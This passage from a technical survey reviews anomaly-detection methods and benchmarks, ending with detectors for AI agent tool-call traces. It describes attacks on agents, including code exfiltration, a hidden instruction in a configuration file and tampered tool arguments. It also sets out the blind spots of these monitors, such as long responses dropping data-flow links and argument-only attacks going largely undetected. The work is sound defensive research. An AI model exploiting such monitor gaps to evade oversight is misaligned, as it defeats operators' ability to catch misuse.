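Coordinated misuse can instead leave every link looking normal. Suppose 500 agents each contact filedrop once this hour, and each has now done so 5 times in 20 hours. Every link scores 2.4. MIDAS-R catches this case because the filedrop node has *a* = 500 and *s* = 2,500, which gives a score of about 1,180. But if the agents spread their contacts over 500 hosts, or only exchange messages within their group at their usual rate, no node count rises, and only the pattern of who contacts whom changes.

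Snapshot models can detect part of such a pattern if that part falls within the few steps their convolutions cover. TGN keeps a memory for each node but not for the whole graph, which Rossi and colleagues leave to future work. Other detectors look for groups directly. AnoGraph, an earlier method that Lee and colleagues review, searches for dense parts of the graph, so it could also flag a team of agents working closely together on a large legitimate project.

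### Memory and computing cost

Count-based detectors need by far the least computation. Bhatia and colleagues processed 4.5 million links in less than a second with each version of MIDAS on an ordinary computer. The computation per link stays constant as the graph grows.

SLADE also does a constant amount of computation per link, but much more of it. Each score takes over a million multiplications, because it uses up to 20 recent partners and memories of 256 numbers. A single graphics processor could probably still keep up with the invented service's 350 calls a second. Lee and colleagues measured SLADE as about 4.6 times as fast as TGN. In Rossi and colleagues' tests, adding the memory made TGN about three times slower but raised its precision in predicting links by nearly 4%.

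Storage is the larger burden. SLADE keeps the current and previous memory of every node, about 2 KB per node, so 10 million nodes need about 20 GB, compared with 160 MB for the two tables of MIDAS. If agents got new names each session, storage would grow by at least 2 GB a day. The operator would have to delete the memories of inactive nodes, and any node that returned after that would start again with no history.

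## What benchmark tests show about these detectors

Benchmarks run many detectors on the same labelled data to measure how often each one finds real anomalies. The results depend heavily on where the anomalies come from and how evaluators score the detectors.

### Flawed data sets and point adjustment

In 2021, Wu and Keogh criticised the public data sets used to compare time series detectors for four flaws, which Liu and Paparrizos (2024) list in *The Elephant in the Room*. Some anomalies are so trivial that a very simple rule finds them. Some series contain far too many anomalies for events that should be rare. Some labels are wrong. For example, Liu and Paparrizos show a series with two similar spikes, only one of which is labelled as an anomaly. Finally, anomalies often come near the end of a series, as happens when a recording stops at a breakdown. This "run-to-failure" bias rewards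 a detector that simply flags the last few values.

Wu and Keogh published a replacement collection of 250 single-channel series with one anomaly each. Liu and Paparrizos object that most of these anomalies are artificial, that real series usually contain several, and that other suspicious stretches in the collection are labeled normal. They also defend some of the trivial data because it is useful to know when a sophisticated detector fails on an easy case.

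The usual measure of success was also misleading. Many papers used point adjustment, which counts every moment of an anomaly as detected if the detector flags at least one. This makes some sense, since a single alarm during a fault may be enough to alert an operator. But Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that point adjustment can let random scores match or beat complex detectors.

Suppose 100 consecutive minutes of a 1,000-minute series are faulty. A random detector that flags each minute with a probability of 2% flags, on average, 2 faulty minutes and 18 normal ones. A real detector flags 40 faulty minutes and 20 normal ones. The F1 score is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of faulty minutes flagged, *FP* the number of normal minutes flagged and *FN* the number of faulty minutes missed.

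| Detector | Faulty minutes flagged | Normal minutes flagged | F1 | Point-adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Real | 40 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The random detector has an 87% chance of flagging at least one faulty minute. If it does, point adjustment credits it with all 100, and it scores higher than the real detector because it flagged two fewer normal minutes. Longer anomalies make a lucky hit even more likely. In a synthetic example by Liu and Paparrizos, point adjustment raised the F1 of a random score from 0.12 to 0.73. When they compared a random score with 32 real detectors on benchmark data, it ranked 26th by point-adjusted F1, ahead of several real detectors.

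### How TSB-AD selects and scores

Liu and Paparrizos built the TSB-AD benchmark to fix these problems. It contains 1,070 series from 40 data sets, 870 with a single channel and 200 with several. It compares 40 algorithms, of which 25 are statistical, 10 are neural networks and 5 are pretrained models.

Four people checked the series for flaws, with help from the detectors themselves. They accepted a label if at least one detector, at some threshold, could find the anomaly without misses or false alarms. If none could, they allowed up to two misses and two false alarms, and then extended the label or cut the doubtful part out of the series. If every detector still missed the anomaly and similar patterns occurred elsewhere in the series, they discarded it. They kept some anomalies that no detector found, after using artificial anomalies to check that the series gave enough context.

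According to the project page for *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), this left only 17 of 58 series from IOPS, a collection of data on web services and machine health. It left 111 of 210 from WSD, which holds service measurements from large internet companies.

This filter removes bad labels, but it also favours anomalies that existing detectors can find. Liu and Paparrizos partly intend this, because they want anomalies that a detector can identify from the series alone. An operator can't discard the difficult faults, so detectors would probably score lower on raw telemetry.

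For their main measure, they chose VUS-PR, the "volume under the surface" of precision and recall. AUPRC judges each moment separately, so a detector whose score peaks two minutes late loses credit even if the delay hardly matters. VUS-PR adds a tolerance:

1. The evaluator chooses a buffer width and gives the moments just outside each anomaly a partial label between 0 and 1.
2. The evaluator computes the area under the curve of precision against recall, over all thresholds.
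3. The evaluator repeats this for buffer widths up to a maximum and averages the areas.

The curves for the different widths, placed side by side, form the surface in the name. The evaluation in *Anlu* uses 250 thresholds and sets the maximum width from the main period of each series.

VUS-PR changed less than other measures when Liu and Paparrizos shifted the labels in time, and it was only 0.09 for the random score in the synthetic example. By contrast, the affiliation F-score, a popular measure based on the distance between predicted and true anomalies, was at least 0.93 even for predictions that missed the anomaly completely.

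### Why simple methods often win

The table shows average results for some of the detectors on the single-channel series. "Sub-PCA" is principal component analysis applied to sliding windows, and "CNN" is a convolutional network that forecasts the next value. Event-based F1 counts each anomaly once, however long it lasts.

| Detector | Kind | VUS-PR | Event-based F1 | Point-adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
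| Sub-PCA | statistical | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | pretrained | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matrix profile | statistical | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| CNN | neural | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| TimesFM | pretrained | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Isolation forest | statistical | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Autoencoder | neural | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Anomaly Transformer | neural | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Sub-PCA has the highest VUS-PR, but it is only 0.42 out of a possible 1. The Anomaly Transformer comes last, and its AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance. Under point adjustment, TimesFM leads Sub-PCA by a wide margin, which helps explain why earlier papers reported so much progress from neural networks.

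Much of Sub-PCA's advantage over the forecasting models comes from the length of the anomalies, which average 321 values in the evaluation data. The TimesFM versions in the test used windows of at most 96 values. A long anomaly soon fills that window, and the forecasts adapt to it, as they did when Uray and colleagues tested TimesFM. Sub-PCA doesn't adapt this way. However, TimesFM and Chronos rank first and third on point anomalies, where the window still contains normal values.

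Extra complexity also brought little benefit, and simple convolutional and recurrent networks generally beat transformers. Liu and Paparrizos add that earlier comparisons had overlooked Sub-PCA for years, so new detectors could look impressive without being compared with one of the strongest existing methods.

Neural networks do better when the evaluation counts events. CNN and TimesFM clearly beat Sub-PCA on event-based F1, perhaps because a sharp peak at the start of a fault is enough to count as a detection. The random score in the synthetic example still got an event-based F1 of 0.21, but luck inflates this measure much less than it inflates point-adjusted F1. An operator who needs one prompt alarm per incident might therefore prefer a detector that ranks lower on VUS-PR.

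Neural networks also do better on series with several channels. CNN and OmniAnomaly, a recurrent network, share the highest average VUS-PR there, at 0.31. Liu and Paparrizos conclude that complex cases may need greater modelling capacity. However, ordinary PCA also scores 0.31 with far less computation.

### Pretrained models on data from computer services

An average over heart recordings, water plants and spacecraft may be a poor guide for an AI service. The results for individual data sets are more relevant, because several come from computer systems. Each row gives the VUS-PR of three detectors:

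| Data | Sub-PCA | MOMENT, fine-tuned | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSD (web services) | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| IOPS (web services and machines) | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Yahoo (production traffic, partly synthetic) | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Exathlon (computing cluster) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| NEK (network equipment) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

The highest value in each row is also the highest among all 32 detectors tested on single-channel series, so a pretrained model leads on four of the six data sets. The overall winner does badly on web services. Anomaly length again explains part of the pattern. Anomalies last an average of 2.5 values in the Yahoo data and 1,577 in the Exathlon series.

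Part of MOMENT's lead may come from its training data, which included anomaly detection data sets. Liu and Paparrizos checked this with a subset that MOMENT's developers had kept for evaluation. The fine-tuned model's VUS-PR fell from 0.39 on the full benchmark to 0.14 on that subset, while KShapeAD, a statistical method that groups windows by shape, fell only from 0.40 to 0.32. Liu and Paparrizos see this as a sign of contamination. But the subset may contain anomalies that suit KShapeAD better, so the comparison doesn't prove that MOMENT had memorised the other series. Telemetry that has never been public would give a cleaner test.

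### TAB and the results of 2026

Qiu and colleagues surveyed 100 recent studies and found that more than half used at most four multivariate data sets. Their TAB benchmark has 1,635 single-channel series and 29 multivariate data sets. They tested 46 methods on the single-channel series and 40 on the multivariate data sets, without point adjustment.

On single-channel series, classical methods, including k-means clustering and a wavelet-based method, did best on average in TAB, which supports the main result of TSB-AD. On multivariate data, neural networks such as TimesNet and CATCH were among the best methods when trained on all the available data, alongside k-means and nearest-neighbour distance. Training on the multivariate data clearly improved pretrained models, but Qiu and colleagues still rate pretrained and language-model-based methods as relatively poor overall.

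In TAB's single-channel tests, isolated extreme values were the easiest anomalies to find, and mixtures of several types were the hardest. Neural and pretrained models suited point anomalies, while classical methods suited longer ones. Among the classical methods, density-based ones did well on changes in trend, and distance-based ones did well on unusual shapes.

However, the two benchmarks rank some methods differently. TimesNet and nearest-neighbour distance are strong on TAB's multivariate data, but on TSB-AD's multivariate data they score only 0.19 and 0.18, compared with 0.31 for the leaders. The benchmarks use different data sets and different procedures. For TSB-AD, Liu and Paparrizos chose each method's settings on separate tuning series. For TAB, Qiu and colleagues tried several settings and kept the best results. For measures that need a threshold, they also tried ten values and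 reported the best. An operator without labels can't choose settings or thresholds this way, so TAB's results are closer to an upper limit on performance in deployment than to a forecast of it.

Training time also varies widely. On a three-channel New York transport dataset, Qiu and colleagues needed about 1,200 seconds to train MOMENT and 0.13 seconds to fit PCA. The difference matters more for a service that must retrain its detector often because its traffic changes.

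Later work has produced stronger pretrained models, but no method that is best in every case. *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists leading entries from TSB-AD's public leaderboard for single-channel series, including fine-tuned versions of MOMENT and TSPulse, an adapted TimeRCD, a neural network called StreamVAE and a statistical method called MMPAD. The paper notes that the pretrained models were trained on outside data and then further trained on the benchmark's tuning series. Their scores therefore reflect more data as well as a different design.

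In its own comparison on TSB-AD, *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) identifies TimeRCD as the strongest non-classical competitor. TimeRCD was trained on synthetic series, so its result is less likely than MOMENT's to come from having seen the test data in training. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) adapts pretrained models but still compares them with rules that fit in one line of code, which is sensible given the earlier results.

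Tests on a few series remain common, and they can be misleading because the gap between two detectors can vary widely from one series to another. *Graph Foundation Models Can Become Effective Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detectors* (2026) reports results on three individual series from older data sets. On a series from a Mars rover, one of its models reaches an AUPRC of 0.69, compared with 0.03 for PaAno, a recent neural detector. On a series from a satellite, the same model reaches 0.42 and PaAno reaches 0.39, and PaAno has the better F1. The paper that introduced PaAno, *PaAno* (2026), compares it with 48 other methods on all of TSB-AD, which is a much better basis for a ranking.

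### Injected and real anomalies in graphs

Real labels are even scarcer for dynamic graphs, so researchers often add artificial anomalies to real data. The BAG benchmark of Hua and colleagues compares 25 models on ten data sets, seven with artificial anomalies and three with real ones. They trained each model on the earliest 50% of the links, used the next 20% to choose its best version and tested it on the last 30%. A random split would have let the models learn from events that happened after the ones they were tested on.

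Hua and colleagues injected anomalies by dividing the nodes into communities and linking random pairs of nodes from different communities at random times, until these links made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Every such link is a structural anomaly. The real anomalies come from Wikipedia, Reddit and MOOC, a set of online courses, and many involve familiar nodes or links. Temporal anomalies make up 82.8% of the real anomalies in Reddit, 62.7% in Wikipedia and 48.0% in MOOC.

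The different kinds of model performed similarly on injected anomalies. Some networks that ignored time did about as well as specialised detectors, so the test apparently required little information about how a graph changes. The test also resembled the training task of telling real links from random pairs of nodes.

Nearly every model did much worse on real anomalies, and AUPRC fell the most. This happened even though Hua and colleagues gave the models an advantage by training them with labelled examples. Part of the drop occurs because the real anomalies are much rarer, at 0.05% to 0.99% of links, and AUPRC falls with the base rate even if the detector is equally good. When Hua and colleagues injected fewer anomalies into one data set, most measures fell sharply, but AUROC stayed fairly stable.

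Detection on the Wikipedia dataset also depended on the kind of anomaly. DyGrAE, a snapshot model, gave temporal anomalies and normal links almost the same scores. CAWN, an event-stream model, separated structural anomalies from normal links but missed most of the temporal ones. The temporal anomalies it detected usually scored between the normal links and the structural anomalies.

This is the best evidence in favour of event-stream models. They consistently beat snapshot models on real anomalies, and TGN, GraphMixer and FreeDyG did well on both real and injected ones. They also needed more time and more GPU memory. The size of their advantage is less certain, because Hua and colleagues found that snapshot models do worse with too many or too few snapshots. Each data set had 20 snapshots, which may have been too few for one as large as Reddit.

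Injection methods have changed only partly. *Online Test-Time Adaptation for Generalizable Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) still links unconnected nodes to create anomalies when a data set has no labels. *Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection with Extremely Limited Labels in Dynamic Graphs* (2025) injects anomalies at a rate of 3% to reflect how rare they are in reality, but that is about 20 times the rate in the Wikipedia data set and 60 times the rate in the Reddit data set.

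Tian and colleagues use a harder test. They create temporal anomalies by giving links random times, and structural anomalies by giving links random destinations. To test whether a detector can recognise a new kind of anomaly, they include only temporal anomalies in the training data but both kinds in the test data, each at a rate of 0.05%. However, a familiar link at a random time is a mild disturbance compared with a runaway agent that sends a thousand requests a minute.

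Researchers can at least report data sets with observed anomalies separately from those with injected ones. *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this for graphs that don't change, using eight data sets of the first kind and nine of the second.

### Results for nodes against the base rate

Hua and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when a node becomes anomalous. They used only event-stream models here, because a node can have several different labels within one snapshot. The best results look very different depending on the measure:

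| Data | Base rate | Best AUPRC | Multiple of chance | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOC | 0.99% | 7.91% (TCL) | 8 | 73.7% (TCL) |
| Wikipedia | 0.14% | 3.30% (SAD) | 24 | 87.2% (CAWN) |
| Reddit | 0.05% | 0.25% (FreeDyG) | 5 | 68.2% (FreeDyG) |

All these detectors rank anomalies better than chance, and on Wikipedia the improvement is large. But AUPRC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, so a value of 3.30% corresponds to about 30 alarms for each true one, and 0.25% to about 400. The Reddit figure may also overstate the detector's improvement over chance. Tian and colleagues found that anomalies make up 0.08% of the last 40% of that data, and against this higher rate 0.25% is only about three times chance.

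Small differences between the top detectors' scores mean little. The Wikipedia data set has only 217 anomalies, according to *DP-DGAD* (2025), so the last 30% of the data contains about 65 if they are evenly spread. With so few anomalies, TCL's AUPRC of 3.19% is practically the same as SAD's 3.30%. Rankings also change from one data set to another. CAWN has the best AUROC on Wikipedia but the worst on MOOC.

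Even the real labels need careful interpretation. The anomalies in the Wikipedia and Reddit datasets are banned users, so the labels depend on what moderators noticed and chose to punish. In MOOC, an anomaly is a student dropping out of a course. *DP-DGAD* reports 4,066 drop-outs among 7,047 users, so more than half the users dropped out if each did so at most once. Drop-outs are rare as a share of all clicks but common among users, so a model that predicts them well may not have learned to recognise misuse.

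### From a ranking to a live service

A benchmark can show which of two detectors ranks anomalies better on the same data, with the same preparation and scoring. That helps an operator choose a few candidates, but it doesn't predict how many alarms those detectors will produce. In TSB-AD's single-channel evaluation data, 4.5% of values are anomalous on average. A detector with 50% recall and a 3% false positive rate would have 44% precision at that base rate. If only one minute in 10,000 were anomalous, the same detector's precision would fall to about 0.17%.

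A high AUROC can hide the same problem. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 87.2%. A threshold that catches half the anomalies then has a false positive rate of about 5.4%. The invented coding-agent service has 100 bad sessions among 1,000,000 a day, so the detector would catch 50 of them and raise about 54,000 false alarms daily.

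*DynGraphAgentBench* (2026), which reuses some of BAG's data, therefore also reports how many anomalies a review queue of fixed length would contain. If the service's reviewers can read 200 sessions a day, this measure counts how many of the 100 bad sessions are among the 200 with the highest scores. Unlike AUPRC, it accounts for how many sessions the staff can review.

Benchmark scores also provide little information about detection delay. In the synthetic examples of Liu and Paparrizos, VUS-PR gives a prediction the same score whether it is early or late by the same amount. The metric's tolerance for mistimed predictions depends on the period of the series, so for traffic with a daily cycle it could extend to hours. An operator trying to stop data theft may care more about whether an alarm comes after two minutes or two hours than about how the detectors rank.

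The test conditions are also more orderly than those of a live service. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) says that each TSB-AD series begins with a clean section for training, while an operator's baseline may already contain faults. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), a newer benchmark, notes that TSB-AD doesn't label each channel separately. TSB-AD results therefore don't show whether a detector would direct the operator to the right measurement.

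None of the data sets in TSB-AD or BAG records a deployed language model or its agents. The web-service series are probably a fair guide to slow responses, failed requests and sudden jumps in traffic, since AI services have these problems too. Those series contain nothing like an agent that follows instructions hidden in a file, or a model that starts to refuse legitimate requests. In the graph data, a banned Reddit user is perhaps the nearest equivalent to an abusive account, and the detectors did worst at finding those users.

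## Tests on the tool-call records of AI agents

A few research groups have tested detectors on traces from language-model agents. Most of the attacks and faults in these traces are artificial, so the results mainly show how well a detector finds the kinds of tampering its testers thought of.

### From a trace to a graph

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) turns agent sessions into graphs and trains classifiers to tell attacked sessions from normal ones. Each tool call is a node. Sequential links join each call to the next, and data-flow links join a call to any later call that seems to reuse its response. The method detects reuse by searching the later call's arguments for the response's first 50 characters, or for any word longer than four characters among the response's first five words. It ignores responses of more than 1,000 characters because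 they could produce false matches.

Suppose an agent at the invented coding-agent service makes four calls:

| Call | Tool | Arguments | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | list_files | src | billing.py invoices.py |
| 2 | read_file | src/billing.py | 3,104 characters of code |
| 3 | shell | pytest billing.py | 12 passed |
| 4 | web_request | host filedrop, with the same 3,104 characters | ok |

The graph has four nodes and three sequential links (1–2, 2–3 and 3–4). The name "billing.py" from the first response appears in the arguments of calls 2 and 3, which adds the data-flow links 1–2 and 1–3. The stolen code passes from call 2 to call 4, but the graph has no link between those calls because the file is longer than 1,000 characters. The links also have no direction, so reversing the order of the calls would produce the same sequential links.

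Zavrak described each node in two ways. The metadata version contains the tool's name, the length of the response and a number computed from the arguments. The text version contains an embedding of the arguments and another of the response, each based on at most the first 512 characters. A graph network then twice mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, and combines all the nodes into one description of the session. A plain neural network, used for comparison, combines the nodes without mixing, so it ignores the links.

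### Text, metadata and links

The main data came from *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a security benchmark with 80 tasks such as managing a calendar or searching a database. Fu, Yuan and Wang wrote two sets of attack text for each of 29 tools. Each attack replaces either the arguments of a tool call or its response. They combined these attacks in up to 2²ⁿ − 1 ways for a task with *n* tools, or 63 ways for a task with three.

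Zavrak used 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, and kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks. The results are averages over three runs with different splits:

| Classifier | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE (graph network) | metadata | 0.640 |
| GraphSAGE | text | 0.917 |
| GCN (graph network) | text | 0.902 |
| Neural network without links | text | 0.896 |
| GAT (graph network) | text | 0.891 |
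| Logistic regression without links | text | 0.917 |
| Random forest without links | text | 0.974 |
| XGBoost without links | text | 0.975 |

The text made the largest difference, raising GraphSAGE's AUROC from 0.640 to 0.917. The links added at most 0.021, and GAT did slightly worse than the network without them. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, beat every graph network. Logistic regression, which only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, matched the best graph network.

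The differences between the neural networks are too small to rank them. In a separate five-fold test, again with no shared tasks, GAT scored 0.944 instead of 0.891. Changing the test procedure therefore moved its score by twice the largest difference between the networks in the table.

The detector's recall also depended on what the attack changed. In one run, GraphSAGE caught 458 of 527 attacks that altered both arguments and responses (a recall of 0.869) and 63 of 77 that altered only responses (0.818), but just 21 of 57 that altered only arguments (0.368). Zavrak explains that replacing one argument, such as a file path, may change the embedding no more than ordinary variation does. The mix of attacks raises the overall recall, because about 82% of those in the data alter both. That share results largely from how Fu and colleagues combined their attacks. With three tools, 49 of the 63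 combinations affect both arguments and responses.

Some scores also look better than they are because 86% of the sessions contain an attack. Scoring sessions at random would already give an AUPRC of about 0.86, compared with GraphSAGE's 0.974.

All these classifiers learn from labelled attacks, which operators rarely have in large numbers. With 10% of the labels, or about 350 sessions, GAT's AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.800. With 1% it was 0.584, not far above chance. Training the network on normal sessions first did not help.

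### What training and test data share

When Zavrak split the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, GAT's metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898 without any change to the detector. The text score rose from 0.891 to 0.992.

Zavrak attributes the increase to memorised tasks. Each task uses its own set of tools, so a classifier can identify the task from the tool names. The task helps predict the label because of how RAS-Eval combines attacks. A task with one tool has at most 3 attacked versions, while a task with three tools has up to 63. Eight language models ran the normal tasks, so each task has about eight normal sessions. Without any information about attacks, a classifier could label every session of the one-tool task "normal" and be right about 73% of the time (8 of 11), and label every session of the three-tool task "attacked" and be right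 about 89% of the time (63 of 71).

Separating the tasks between training and testing solves only part of the problem. A classifier could still learn that sessions with more tools are more often attacked. Fu and colleagues also reused their attack templates across tasks, so if two tasks use the same database tool, the same malicious query may appear in training under one task and in testing under the other. A fairer test of new attacks would also use different templates for training and testing.

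The language model behind each session is another possible clue. The normal sessions come from eight models, but the attacked ones all come from GLM-4-Flash. Zavrak found that metadata did not identify GLM-4-Flash among the normal sessions, but points out that the text might. A detector could then get part of its score by recognising that model's writing style. There were too few normal GLM-4-Flash sessions to test this.

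Scores were much lower on ATBench, where the best classifier, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.784. Zavrak calls both data sets "real-world", but Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) state in *ATBench* that all 1,000 of their sessions are synthetic. They built safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario. In the safe version, the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly. Tool names and topic are therefore weak clues, and a classifier that memorised one version could easily mislabel the other.

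Language models that read the whole session also struggled. GPT-5.4, the best of the 17 that Li and colleagues tested, had a recall of 87.1% and a precision of 68.5%, which implies false alarms on about 40% of the safe sessions. Li and colleagues warn against treating their data as equivalent to traces from deployed agents.

### Learning the normal order of calls

A detector can instead learn which sequences of calls are normal, without any labelled attacks. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this by assigning each tool to a level. In the paper's example, a clinic agent looks up valid symptom keywords, asks which departments a patient should visit, and then fetches a checklist from each department. The order of the checklists varies, so all the checklist tools belong on one level. If a patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs two departments, TraceAegis splits the session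 into two short sequences, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.

A language model then writes a rule for each sequence, such as that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar sequence. If all the sequences are familiar, a language model checks whether the session fits their rules. For example, TraceAegis would flag a session that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic, even though the order of calls is normal.

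Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchasing requests. Half of the abnormal sessions had unfamiliar sequences, and half had familiar sequences with the wrong content. On the purchasing data, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of the five language models they tested. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 sessions with wrong content, depending on the model. Without TraceAegis, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the five models, caught 134 of the unfamiliar sequences and only 13 of the sessions with wrong content.

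The perfect score on unfamiliar sequences is partly due to how they are defined, since a detector that flags every new sequence will catch them. It is harder to avoid flagging normal sessions that contain a new sequence, and splitting sessions into shorter sequences helps with this. In the clinic test, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, removing the levels lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 70.8%.

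Liu and colleagues also had a company's internal security testers attack an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 anomalies (94.3%) in the order or content of the agent's steps. This figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how often normal sessions would trigger an alarm.

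TraceAegis suits agents with a fixed workflow much better than it would suit the invented coding service. A coding agent may read a file, edit it and read it again. Because reading comes both before and after editing, the method puts the two tools on the same level. If the same happens with the other tools, all of them end up on one level and each "sequence" is a single tool. The call-order check could then detect only tools that no agent had used before.

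### Detection during a session and after it

Zavrak's detectors and TraceAegis examine a session after it has ended, so at the coding-agent service, an alarm would come after the code had reached filedrop. The alarm could still help the company investigate the theft and suspend the account. To prevent the theft, a detector has to decide before call 4, with only three calls to examine.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect errors during a session. At fixed intervals, a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained for this task, reads the record so far and reports whether it contains an error and at which step. If it finds one, the system stops the agent, returns to the state before the error and tries again.

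TrajAD was trained and tested on 31,742 successful sessions and a faulty copy of each. Each copy has one altered step, and a language model wrote the rest of the session to fit the change. The faults include wrong tool calls, needless loops and work that continues after the task is done. TrajAD reached a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%. It found the exact faulty step and described the error in 53.8% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the same model without this training.

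Sharing tasks between training and test data did not seem to inflate TrajAD's detection results much. Liu and colleagues trained the detector without any tasks set in simulated physical environments, then tested it only on those tasks. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty sessions, was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% when training included such tasks. Its success at finding the exact step of an error fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%. However, a language model wrote the later steps of the faulty sessions in every domain, so a detector might recognise that model's style instead of the errors.

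These results also don't show how TrajAD would perform in the middle of a session. The faulty sessions in its test data continue after the error, while a check during a live session may come immediately after the faulty step. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If the service checked each 30-call session every five calls, and each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, TrajAD would interrupt about 6% of healthy sessions at least once.

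*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) combines diagnosis after a failed run with checks during the next attempt. It represents each step as a node containing the agent's observation, reasoning, action and result. Links connect consecutive steps and steps that share a file, record or error. A graph network learned normal behaviour from 21,143 successful runs, mostly programming and command-line work, by predicting hidden links and details. A step gets a high anomaly score if the network predicts its surroundings poorly. An isolation forest also looks for steps that are unusual within the run.

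A language model uses the suspicious steps to explain the failure and write advice for the next attempt. During that attempt, further checks detect repeated calls or departures from the advice and can send the agent a correction. Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTether on 123 customer-service tasks that an agent had failed. With up to three more attempts, AgentTether solved 85, while simply trying again solved 53.

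It was less impressive at locating errors. In 56 of 78 failed banking tasks with a wrong or missing tool action, the suspicious region included the first such error. That share is hard to judge without knowing the size of the regions, since large ones would include many errors by chance. The highest-scoring step was a median of 5.5 steps from the error, compared with 6.0 for a simple rule that favours recent steps.

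The checks during the new attempt helped on balance, but sometimes did harm. Of the banking tasks, 13 succeeded only with the checks and 3 succeeded only without them. Those 3 received an average of 29 corrections each, compared with 11 for the other 13. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated warnings around a necessary action could make the agent change its plan instead of completing the task. They tested AgentTether on ordinary errors, not attacks. They also tested it only on tasks that had already failed, so the results don't show how often its diagnosis would flag a healthy session.

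### Precision when attacks are rare

XGBoost had a recall of 0.927 and a false positive rate of 0.071 on RAS-Eval. If 1 in 1,000 of the invented service's sessions were attacked, ten times the rate assumed earlier for bad sessions, the detector would raise 927 true alarms and about 70,900 false ones on a day with 1,000,000 sessions. Its precision would be about 1.3%, compared with 98.8% at the proportion of attacks in RAS-Eval.

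The table gives the same conversion for other detectors. Some of its false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. For TraceAegis, the published figures imply a test with 300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions.

| Detector and data | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at the test's proportions | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 98.8% | 1.3% |
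| Random forest, RAS-Eval | 96.6% | 19.1% | 96.9% | 0.5% |
| Random forest, ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% | 74% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, ATBench | 87.1% | 40% | 68.5% | 0.2% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 96.3% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 2.8% |
| TraceAegis with Gemini 2.0 Flash, purchasing | 86.3% | 1.0% | 98.9% | 8% |

Even the best precision at this base rate means more than ten false alarms for each true alarm. This precision estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on three false alarms among 300 normal sessions. The actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%, which would put the precision anywhere from about 30% down to 3%.

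The test sets are too small to show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough. For half of XGBoost's alarms to be true at this base rate, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require about 3,200 normal sessions without a false alarm, but each of Zavrak's test splits contained only about 120 normal sessions.

A detector with a precision of 1.3% can still serve as a first filter. XGBoost would reduce the million sessions to about 72,000 and keep nearly 93% of the attacks. A check that uses more compute, such as a language model that reads each session, could then examine those 72,000. But this second check would need a low false positive rate on the normal sessions that XGBoost had flagged.

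### Whether the graph is worth building

Zavrak's results may mean that graphs add little to detecting attacks on agents. Three kinds of classifier that did not use links matched or beat the best graph network. The graphs also took more work to build, and an operator who has the text can get a better result with XGBoost.

Alternatively, the data may contain few attacks that a graph could reveal. In RAS-Eval, the attacks replace arguments and responses, not the choice or order of tools. In ATBench, safe and unsafe sessions come from the same scenarios, and half of the sessions have at most two or three tool calls. A graph of two calls has a single sequential link, whether or not there is an attack. Zavrak's graphs also omit the direction of each link and the data flows from long responses, so even an attack that reversed the order of two calls could be hard to detect.

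TraceAegis supports the second reading, because it caught every unfamiliar sequence in the purchasing test while language models without it missed some. But it used no graph network and instead compared each sequence with a list of known ones. AgentTether solved 69.1% of failed tasks with its graph network and 46.3% without it. But removing the network also removed everything it had learned from the 21,143 successful runs, so the test doesn't separate the value of the links from the value of the training data.

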